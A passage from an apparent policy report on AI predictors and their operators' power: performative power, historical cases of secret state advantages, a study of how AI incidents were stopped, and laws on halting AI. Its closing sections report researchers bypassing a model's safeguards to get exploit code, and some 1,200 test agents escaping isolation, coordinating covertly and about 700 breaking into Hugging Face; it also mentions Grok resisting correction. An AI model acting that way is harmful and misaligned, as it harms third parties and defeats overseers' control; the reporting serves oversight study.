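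But *L* may shrink, because followers can hire the leader's staff, copy published methods and train on its model's answers to customers. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If these rates continued, open models would catch up. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so the estimate needs confirmation from someone with less at stake.

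Open models also make an order to give up a predictor easier to enforce but less effective. The directors' shipping forecasts were right 80 per cent of the time and worth 5 million per decision. Suppose a court takes the predictor away, but the directors can download an older one that is right 76 per cent of the time and worth 4 million per decision. Over twenty decisions, the order then costs them 20 million instead of 100 million. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter them from keeping the original falls from 233 million to 47 million. The directors become much more likely to obey because they have less to lose, but an overseer who wanted to end the company's advantage over its customers would have removed only a fifth of it.

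The overseer could download the open model too. A forecast four months out of date may still be good enough to check whether the directors' claims about their plans are plausible.

### Measuring the power to move people

Scores on tests measure what a model can do, not how much its owner can affect other people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure a firm's ability to steer the people who use its service. Let *z*(*u*) be what person *u* does now, and *z*ᶠ(*u*) what the same person would do if the firm took action *f*, such as changing its predictive model. For *N* people, the firm's performative power is

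max over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*ᶠ(*u*)]

In words, it is the largest average change that the firm could cause by any action open to it.

In the example of the bank whose failure depended on a published forecast, suppose 10 per cent of depositors withdraw their money when the predictor's owner publishes a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the owner publishes 95 per cent instead, the same people withdraw and so do another 80 per cent of all depositors. If withdrawing counts as 1 and not withdrawing as 0, the average change per depositor is 0.8, so the owner's performative power is at least 0.8. If half the depositors followed another company's forecast and ignored this one, this minimum would fall to 0.4.

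The economist Oskar Morgenstern noticed in 1928 that competition can reduce a predictor's influence, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023). For example, a traffic service that millions of drivers use loses some of its influence over traffic when a competitor takes some of its users. A monopoly can have a great deal of this influence, called performative power, but Hardt and colleagues show that two firms can be enough to reduce it to zero if their services are perfect substitutes and people can move freely between them.

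They also prove that a firm with little performative power can do no better than predict accurately from the data it observes. A firm with a lot of it can also push people towards behaviour that suits the firm. An operator who picks one of two self-fulfilling forecasts is pushing people in this way, and performative power measures how much he could achieve.

The measure fits less well when operators keep their forecasts to themselves, as Hirshleifer's corn speculator did until she had placed her bets. An analyst can include her trades among the actions *f*, but the formula uses the most influential action available, whether or not the firm knows about it. The ferry directors could have lobbied before they bought a predictor, so buying it did not raise their maximum. Measuring the predictor's contribution requires comparing what operators do to other people with and without it.

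Experiments would provide the best data on published forecasts. A traffic service could give different forecasts to randomly chosen towns, rather than individual drivers, because drivers in the same town affect one another's journeys. It could then record which roads people took. Nobody should try this with forecasts of bank failures, but accidental outages can provide similar evidence. When a widely used service goes offline for a day, researchers can compare what its users do that day with what they did the day before.

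To study private forecasts, researchers would need the operators' questions, the predictor's answers, the decisions that followed, and the results for customers, rivals or voters. They would also need comparable decisions the operators made without the predictor. To judge whether competition limits the owner's influence, they would need to know how many people depend on the service and how hard it would be for them to leave. The owner holds most of these records and has little reason to share them.

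### How researchers rate the danger

No survey of researchers specifically covers operators who hold a goal-free predictor, but some cover rulers who use AI. The most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian by 2040. The index currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

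The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same. But if AI progress is rapid, the experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more would become authoritarian. The forecast doesn't specify a cause. The experts may have thought that AI would help rulers take control, or that it would put so many people out of work that voters would turn to a strongman.

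*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. More than half said that AI boosting authoritarian control deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half said the same of misinformation and of worsening inequality.

The same survey asked for the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. One version of the question asked specifically about people being unable to control AI systems, and others asked about AI in general. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more. Although 68 per cent thought good outcomes from AI as capable as people were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

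The two figures don't show that researchers worry more about dictators than about runaway machines. "More than half" is the share who think the danger from dictators deserves concern, while "38 to 51 per cent" is the share who give a catastrophe at least a certain probability. A researcher might think that AI will almost certainly help some dictator spy on his citizens, and that there is a 10 per cent chance it will kill everyone, and be much more worried about the second.

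The survey therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Bengio's judgement that a worldwide dictatorship is more likely than loss of control. Testing it would require asking the same researchers how likely each outcome is by the same date. It would also require asking about companies and factions that do not yet govern anyone, because a question about authoritarian control may lead people to think only of existing rulers.

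## How organisations with secret information advantages met attempts at correction

Nobody has yet ordered an organisation to give up a general-purpose predictor, but governments have held other information advantages that somebody had the power to limit. Records show what the holders did in four cases: a secretly owned encryption company, a surveillance database, a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and a satellite signal that the United States deliberately made less accurate. All four involve security agencies, mostly American ones, so they are a better guide to how a ministry might behave than to how a ferry company would.

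### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a firm in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm. They had many of the machines built with weaknesses, and for decades they read the messages of governments that had bought them.

The customers could have ended this by buying their machines elsewhere, but they first had to discover it. Iran came close in 1992, when it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler did not know who owned the company. Crypto AG paid for his release and then dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. The BND, worried about exposure, sold its share in 1993. The CIA bought it despite the same risk and carried on alone until 2018.

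Switzerland could also have stopped the operation, because the company was on its soil. As SecurityWeek reported, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG. The service might have corrected those agencies by exposing them, but it shared in their advantage instead. It used what it knew to decrypt foreign messages itself, and did not tell the responsible minister.

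The public learned the full story in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published an account based partly on an internal CIA history. The parliamentary committee that audits Swiss intelligence (GPDel) opened its inquiry within days. GPDel (2020) reports that a former director of the service refused to take responsibility when confronted with the matter. His successor ordered a review in the summer of 2019, before he knew that journalists were investigating, but the service then played down the importance of the case instead of clarifying the law and the political consequences.

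Government ministers heard about the operation only that autumn, according to Swissinfo, and people in the defence ministry had destroyed files between 2011 and 2014. The GPDel made twelve recommendations, and the government replied to them in May 2021. By then the CIA had already sold the company's assets, so there was no operation left to stop. In the public part of the report, the GPDel also judged the operation legal under Swiss law.

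The governments whose messages the CIA had read hardly complained. Swissinfo suggested that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence. Overseers therefore may not be able to rely on the victims of a secret advantage to come forward, even after the secret is out.

### Section 702 and the FBI's searches

The American surveillance programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had far closer supervision. It lets agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad through US communications companies, without a court order for each target. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the database too. The FBI receives part of the collection and may search it for an American's name only if it has specific facts suggesting that the search will turn up foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews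 the rules every year, and Justice Department lawyers audit searches and report violations to the court.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, gives an official history of what happened. Auditors noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, were inconsistent with both the statute and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The government appealed and lost on record-keeping. The FBI then required its staff to give a written reason for each search for an American, but let them choose the reason from a drop-down menu.

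The violations continued, with FBI staff searching for people arrested around the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". It also noted that the FBI had never asked for the permission the law required before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The government had reported that the FBI made no such searches for Americans in a three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity". Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, testified that the FBI never complied with this requirement in the six years it was in force.

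An April 2022 opinion revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The judge, Rudolph Contreras, was encouraged by the FBI's latest changes but called its compliance problems "persistent and widespread", as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). Four years after the court had found the procedures unlawful, he was still only warning that it might have to substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access.

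Much of the improvement seems to have come from changes to the software. Until 2021, the FBI's systems searched the Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. The FBI made users opt in instead and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batch searches, in which a user enters many names at once with a single justification. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the approval rule began to cover every batch, auditors have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. A law passed in April 2024 required approval for nearly all searches for information about Americans, and a full audit of those searches.

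In the year after that law, auditors judged 127 of 9,089 searches for Americans improper, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Most of the 127 were typing errors or procedural failures, such as a missing approval. In 18 cases the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. Later official figures are similar. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 98.9 per cent, and a report by the staff of a federal privacy board, as summarised by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), gives 98.5 per cent. Because the 278,000 is a raw count, we cannot calculate exactly how much the rate improved. But differences in counting could not explain such a large drop in known violations.

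Carelessness and confusion explain many of the violations, but incentives may also have played a role. FBI staff must label each search as being for an American or not. In 2021, more than 90 per cent of the labelling errors that auditors found left Americans without protections they should have had. In 2022 and 2023, after the FBI had tightened its controls, most errors instead gave foreigners extra protection. Staff who made honest mistakes apparently made whichever kind was easier at the time, though better training may also explain some of the change.

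After the reforms, the number of searches for Americans fell by more than half in 2023, and several officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they feared staff were now failing to run searches they should run. The inspectors did not establish why the number fell or whether the FBI missed any threats as a result.

### What the compliance rate leaves out

The auditors can check every search for an American only if the FBI labels those searches correctly. When they examined 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners, they found 64 that were for Americans. At that rate, 100,000 searches with the foreign label would include about 600 for Americans that the full audit would not cover.

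Searches are even harder to find when staff do not record them as searches. In 2026 the press reported on a secret ruling in which the court objected to "filter tools" that let agency staff narrow a large set of results to particular people, including Americans. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the programme, argues that the agencies avoided both the audit and the annual count because they did not log this filtering as searching. The court ordered them to re-engineer the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026). Without the text of the ruling, outsiders can't judge how often this happened or whether anybody meant to evade the rules. Because the 98.6 per cent compliance rate covers only logged searches, it does not establish the rate for all searches.

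Some of the overseers have become weaker. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the FBI told its staff that the office would become part of another division. The federal privacy board's status is uncertain while courts consider President Trump's dismissal of its Democratic members, according to Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*. Tuccille also reports that when the Cato Institute, a think tank, sued for records of violations, the FBI identified 39,650 pages that might qualify but had released none by June 2026.

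### When the authority ran out

Congress can end the whole programme, and in a sense it did when it let Section 702, which was always temporary, expire on 12 June 2026. Its members had failed to agree on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans. But the agencies did not have to stop, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, because orders already in force stay valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

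The holders have responded by lobbying Congress, which the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA jointly asked in November to restore the law. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that they wanted it restored before January, when a new Democratic majority would probably demand stricter warrant rules. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If nothing passes by 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target.

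This resistance is open and lawful, and some overseers have helped it. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also pressed for a quick renewal. Legislators who receive the intelligence, or who would be blamed for an attack the agencies missed, may see losing it much as the agencies do.

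In 2024, Trump told Congress to "KILL FISA" because he believed the government had used the Act against his campaign. After he returned to office, his administration asked for the power back. He now had the use of a power he had wanted abolished, much as new directors would inherit the use of a company's predictor.

The expiry date still gives Congress unusual leverage, because the agencies lose the power unless a majority votes to continue it, whereas opponents of a permanent law would have needed a majority to repeal it.

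### Software flaws and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies also look for software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. An agency that finds one can use it to break into foreign computers, or report it so that the manufacturer can fix it for everyone. It cannot do both for long, because the flaw can't be used to spy on anyone who has installed the fix.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret and exploit it or disclose it so that it can be fixed. Officials from several agencies, some responsible for spying and others for commerce or defence against cyberattacks, make the decision together. Any correction therefore comes from other parts of the same government. These officials see more than a court or legislature usually would, but they all answer to the president, and the manufacturers and computer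 users who bear the risk take no part in the decision.

The main official figure comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws to manufacturers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 came from reconsidering cases from earlier years. The reconsidered cases are mildly encouraging, since they mean officials sometimes disclose flaws they had kept secret.

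But the appendix omits the number of flaws that the government kept, so we cannot calculate what share the 39 disclosed flaws represent. If the government reviewed 43 flaws that year, it disclosed about 91 per cent of them. If it reviewed 390, it disclosed 10 per cent. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but that figure covered only products made or used in the United States. It also didn't measure the value of the flaws the agency kept. An agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one that gives access to most of the world's computers, and report a rate of 90 per cent.

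Some flaws never reach the review because loopholes in the process let the government exclude them, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The article adds that the law calls for public figures going back to 2018, but the government had published only those for 2023. The 2023 figures do not show how many of the disclosed flaws manufacturers later fixed, because the agencies do not collect that information. Without it, nobody can tell how much the disclosures improved public safety.

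The best-known failure shows how secrecy can harm other people. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after it learned that somebody had stolen its tools. By then it was about to lose its exclusive use of the flaw anyway. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the attack code in April, and in May other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry software, which disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organisations that had not installed the patch.

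### Why the United States stopped blurring GPS

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) with an accurate encrypted signal for itself and a less accurate one for civilians. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it also added deliberate errors to the civilian signal, which could put a receiver off by up to about 100 metres. An enemy with a civilian receiver could find the right town but would struggle to hit a particular building.

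President Bill Clinton, who had the authority to end the policy, ended it on 1 May 2000. Civilian receivers immediately became roughly ten times more accurate. The military did not try to keep the errors in place by other means, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add errors.

By 2000 the advantage the US military gained by degrading the civilian GPS signal had lost most of its value, because users could correct the error. Suppose a receiver stands on a harbour wall whose exact position is known, and the signal puts it 60 metres too far east. A nearby ship's position will be wrong by almost the same amount, so if the harbour broadcasts the error by radio, the ship can subtract it. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, which meant that one part of the government was correcting errors another part had introduced.

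The deliberate errors also caused problems for the United States. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military had too few of its own receivers and gave troops civilian ones, so it switched the errors off. American manufacturers wanted to sell a more accurate product. Russia had a satellite system without deliberate errors, and European governments were planning their own, partly because they did not want to depend on a signal that the US military could degrade.

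Clinton also had a substitute for the policy. The military had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without affecting it elsewhere, and it kept its own encrypted signal. The government had been preparing for the change since 1996, when it announced that it intended to end the policy within ten years. It therefore gave up, as planned, an advantage that had become nearly worthless, and kept most of what it cared about.

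### Comparing the four

| | Crypto AG | Section 702 | Software flaws | GPS errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was secret | The owners and the weaknesses | The targets, the messages and most rulings | The flaws, and how many the government keeps | Only the pattern of errors |
| Who else knew | Swiss intelligence, from 1993 | The court, auditors and some legislators | Officials in the review, and anyone who finds the same flaw | Everybody |
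| Alternatives | Customers could buy other machines | Agencies could seek individual court orders | Agencies could use other flaws | Users could correct the errors or use another system |
| Cost of giving it up | Nearly the whole advantage | High | One tool at a time | Low |
| What the holders did | Hid it until they sold up | Broke rules, reformed, lobbied to keep it | Disclosed some and kept others | Gave it up |

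The organisations resisted correction most when they had most to lose, which fits the formal models. The US government reports that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, whereas by 2000 the deliberate GPS errors protected very little. But the most valuable advantages were also the most secret, so we cannot tell from four cases whether the stakes or the secrecy explains the resistance.

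Alternatives had opposite effects in the GPS and Crypto AG cases. The US government had less reason to keep adding errors to GPS once users could correct them. Crypto AG's owners had more reason for secrecy because their customers could buy from a competitor, and one disclosure would send them away. Operators would be in Crypto AG's position if their predictor were valuable only while others trusted their service. If rivals could soon download an equally good predictor, their position would be closer to that of the US government in 2000.

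Outsiders' knowledge was not enough by itself to bring about correction. Swiss intelligence knew about Crypto AG for more than 25 years and benefited from it. The surveillance court, which gained nothing from the FBI's searches, repeatedly pressed for changes once auditors told it what was happening. But it depended on the auditors for its facts and took years to get results.

### The cases nobody hears about

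An organisation that successfully conceals an advantage leaves no case to study. If nobody had leaked the CIA's internal history, Crypto AG might have passed for an ordinary Swiss company dogged by unproven rumours.

The known cases can understate or overstate how often organisations conceal a secret advantage. Suppose 100 organisations hold one, and half hide it from their overseers while half give it up when asked, so the true rate of concealment is 50 per cent. If outsiders discover one concealer in ten and hear about every surrender, they will know of 5 concealers and 50 organisations that complied, and will put the rate at 9 per cent. But quiet compliance rarely makes news. If outsiders discover the same 5 concealers but hear about only 2 of the 50 surrenders, they will put the rate at 71 per cent.

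Better oversight can also make an organisation look worse. The FBI's violations are well known partly because auditors counted them and a court published its opinions. Nobody has a comparable count for the Crypto AG operation, whose owners read foreign governments' messages for decades.

### From intercepted messages to predictions

A predictor would be harder to take away than most of these advantages. The supply of intercepted messages depends on other people, because telephone and internet companies have to hand them over and Crypto AG's customers had to keep using its machines. Congress can cut off the companies' supply by ending their duty to cooperate. A trained predictor can run on its operators' own computers, and a hidden copy would work as well as the original, though its knowledge would gradually become outdated.

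The people the operators study would also find it harder to protect themselves. A government can replace encryption machines it distrusts, but a legislator can't hide her voting record, speeches and election results, because they are public. A good predictor might work out from these alone which arguments or threats would change her vote.

The FBI's rules depend on searches that usually contain a name, an address or a telephone number. An auditor can see in the log that somebody searched for a senator, and ask why. But an operator could ask a predictor about "a senator from a farming state who faces a close election" and get much the same help without naming anyone. Audit and custody rules for predictors would have to cover questions whose wording may not reveal their purpose.

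The FBI also had to guess whether the court would carry out its threat to restrict access. Operators with a general predictor could estimate the odds, like the ferry directors who feared a fine.

Operators of a predictor should have less need than a spy agency to hide what they learn from an overseer. If the CIA had published what it read through Crypto AG, the company's customers would have changed their machines and the agency could have read nothing more. Operators who publish a forecast lose the private gain from knowing it first, but they can still use the predictor to make new forecasts.

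## How often AI systems have been stopped, and by whom

Most of the record of AI shutdowns concerns only the systems themselves, but stopping a system does not necessarily correct the people who use it. If a court switched off the ferry company's predictor, the directors would still remember that lobbying had a 0.80 chance of saving the licence, and could keep lobbying. To correct them, the court would also have to make them drop the plan.

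### What ended 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for shutdowns in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, applied the questions to the other 1,400, and then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

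Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, recorded what stopped the system in each incident, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible, without seeing each other's answers. Perez fixed the questions before the models began. He fixed the rules for settling their disagreements after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set.

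In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
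| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist output. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to an off-switch, were the least common kind of stop.

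The coding rules do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the study does not count this as a stop. It does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases look similar, so the 80 per cent figure depends partly on which withdrawals the coders counted as stops.

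The 80 per cent figure is also not an estimate for all harmful AI, because people are less likely to report an incident that somebody quietly stopped in time. If another 1,000 such incidents went unreported, the share of all incidents without a stop would be 44 per cent.

### Missing authority and missing technology

The study found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without one, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, something was missing. Usually this was legal or institutional authority to require a stop (506 incidents), and less often it was technology that somebody would have had to build (126). The balance varied greatly with the harm and the system:

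| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and crashed, killing its driver. This is a typical case of missing technology. The car could not detect the danger, so no law could have stopped it in time.

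The agentic systems were mostly vehicles and robots. Perez counts an incident as agentic only if the system pursued an objective over several steps with little supervision. He did not plan this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory.

### Where a goal-free predictor would fit

A predictor that only answers questions would not be agentic in this sense, and its operators would often use it for economic or political advantage. If the off-switch works, the missing piece is an overseer who can make the operators switch the predictor off. On these figures, predictors belong with the systems for which the more common problem was a lack of authority to stop them.

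COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a narrow predictor of this kind. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in 2016, with some cautions. Courts could have stopped using COMPAS without any new technology, but they were both its operators and its obvious overseers.

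Perez argues that the law has long relied on a difference between people, who may resist an order, and machines, which stay inert. When Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, its managers and engineers were responsible for the scheme, and the cars only ran the program. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and US courts sentenced two people to 40 and 84 months in prison. This difference may not hold for AI agents, which may themselves resist being stopped. It would hold for a disinterested predictor, because any resistance would have to come from its operators, as it did at Volkswagen.

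Perez found only two cases of resistance by machines in a record of 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up one political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. He gives no comparable count of operators who resisted.

Some of them are probably among the incidents that were hardest for the two models to classify. Suppose an operator could shut down its own system but no law required it to. One model might code a stop as available, because the operator had a switch, and the other might code it as absent, because nobody could compel the operator to use it. The models disagreed over this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents. Operators with a working predictor and no overseer would also be able to shut down their systems, but nobody could compel them to.

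A lack of legal authority would not always be the only obstacle to stopping a predictor. Of the 51 physical harms where the technology to stop the system was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. These systems took no physical action, and a predictor's answers could hurt people in the same way. If operators put the predictor inside a scaffold that acts by itself, the whole system becomes agentic, and an overseer may lack both the authority and the technical means to stop it.

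### How reliable the coding is

Claude and Codex agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 per cent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez points out that this scale gives lower scores when most incidents share one answer, as they do here.

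Perez settled some of the disagreements between the two models himself and others by rule, and resolved the rest against his own thesis. Resolving the rest the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop from 80 to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83 per cent, so the main finding does not depend on how he resolved the disagreements. But both models can make the same mistake, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

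The finding about missing authority is less certain. The coding rules automatically count harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 were instead cases of missing technology, the share of cases missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. Perez ran a narrower check, reversing only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the share fell no lower than 68 per cent.

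For an overseer worried about a predictor's operators, the most relevant cases are those like COMPAS, in which an institution relied on a system's output and nobody else could make the institution stop. Deepfake cases are more numerous but offer little evidence about this problem.

### Which laws include a power to stop

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. He counts instruments that have been enacted, though several are not yet in force. Three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean law) apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly let somebody suspend a service or end a particular use.

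The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to include a "stop" button or similar control for the people the deploying organisation assigns to oversee the system. That organisation must also stop using the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. The operators of a predictor would therefore both hold the button and decide whether to press it, and the Act gives no public authority the power to press it for them.

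National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 1 billion euros, the maximum is 30 million euros, which may be less than a strong predictor is worth to it. Powers to take a model off the market may also do little about a company that never offers its best model to customers.

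Korea's older law comes closer to giving the government an off-switch. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Because the law covers users, it could apply to operators directly. But the agency can act only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the ferry directors' lobbying would not physically hurt anyone. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident, but operators who use their forecasts quietly may never cause one.

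Under the Californian law, one licensee can lose access to a system while everyone else keeps using it. A developer must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, and the licensee must then stop using the system. An order against a predictor's operators could work the same way, although this law covers only a failure to label.

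The United States has no federal law for stopping AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. It had not become law when Perez wrote in October. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding new models in some circumstances, but do not cover halting one already running.

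### The directive of June 2026

The US government used export controls to stop two models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

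Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The US directive had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied with the directive but contested it, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and outsiders cannot compare its claims with the government's reasons because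 the government never published the directive.

The government also controlled the models' return. It approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) attributes the announcement to the Commerce Secretary. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. By then it had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the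 reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers at CAISI tested the new safeguards.

This is good evidence that a company may obey an order it considers wrong, even at short notice and considerable cost. However, Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for less than three weeks, and giving up the models for good would be a much greater loss for the company. The directive let Anthropic keep both models and did not bar its American staff from using them. At first, it may even have widened the gap in access between insiders and everybody else.

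The legal basis was also narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. An order about foreign nationals would not obviously help if an American board used an American predictor to mislead US regulators.

The government also asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 that month. Perez notes that the request rested only on voluntary agreements, but OpenAI complied under protest. OpenAI released the model in July.

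### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted some of their own work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July, when it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board and got onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI only traced it to its own agents four days later.

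In August, OpenAI said preliminary tests meant it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. It moved the model to isolated test environments and paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Perez, development continued.

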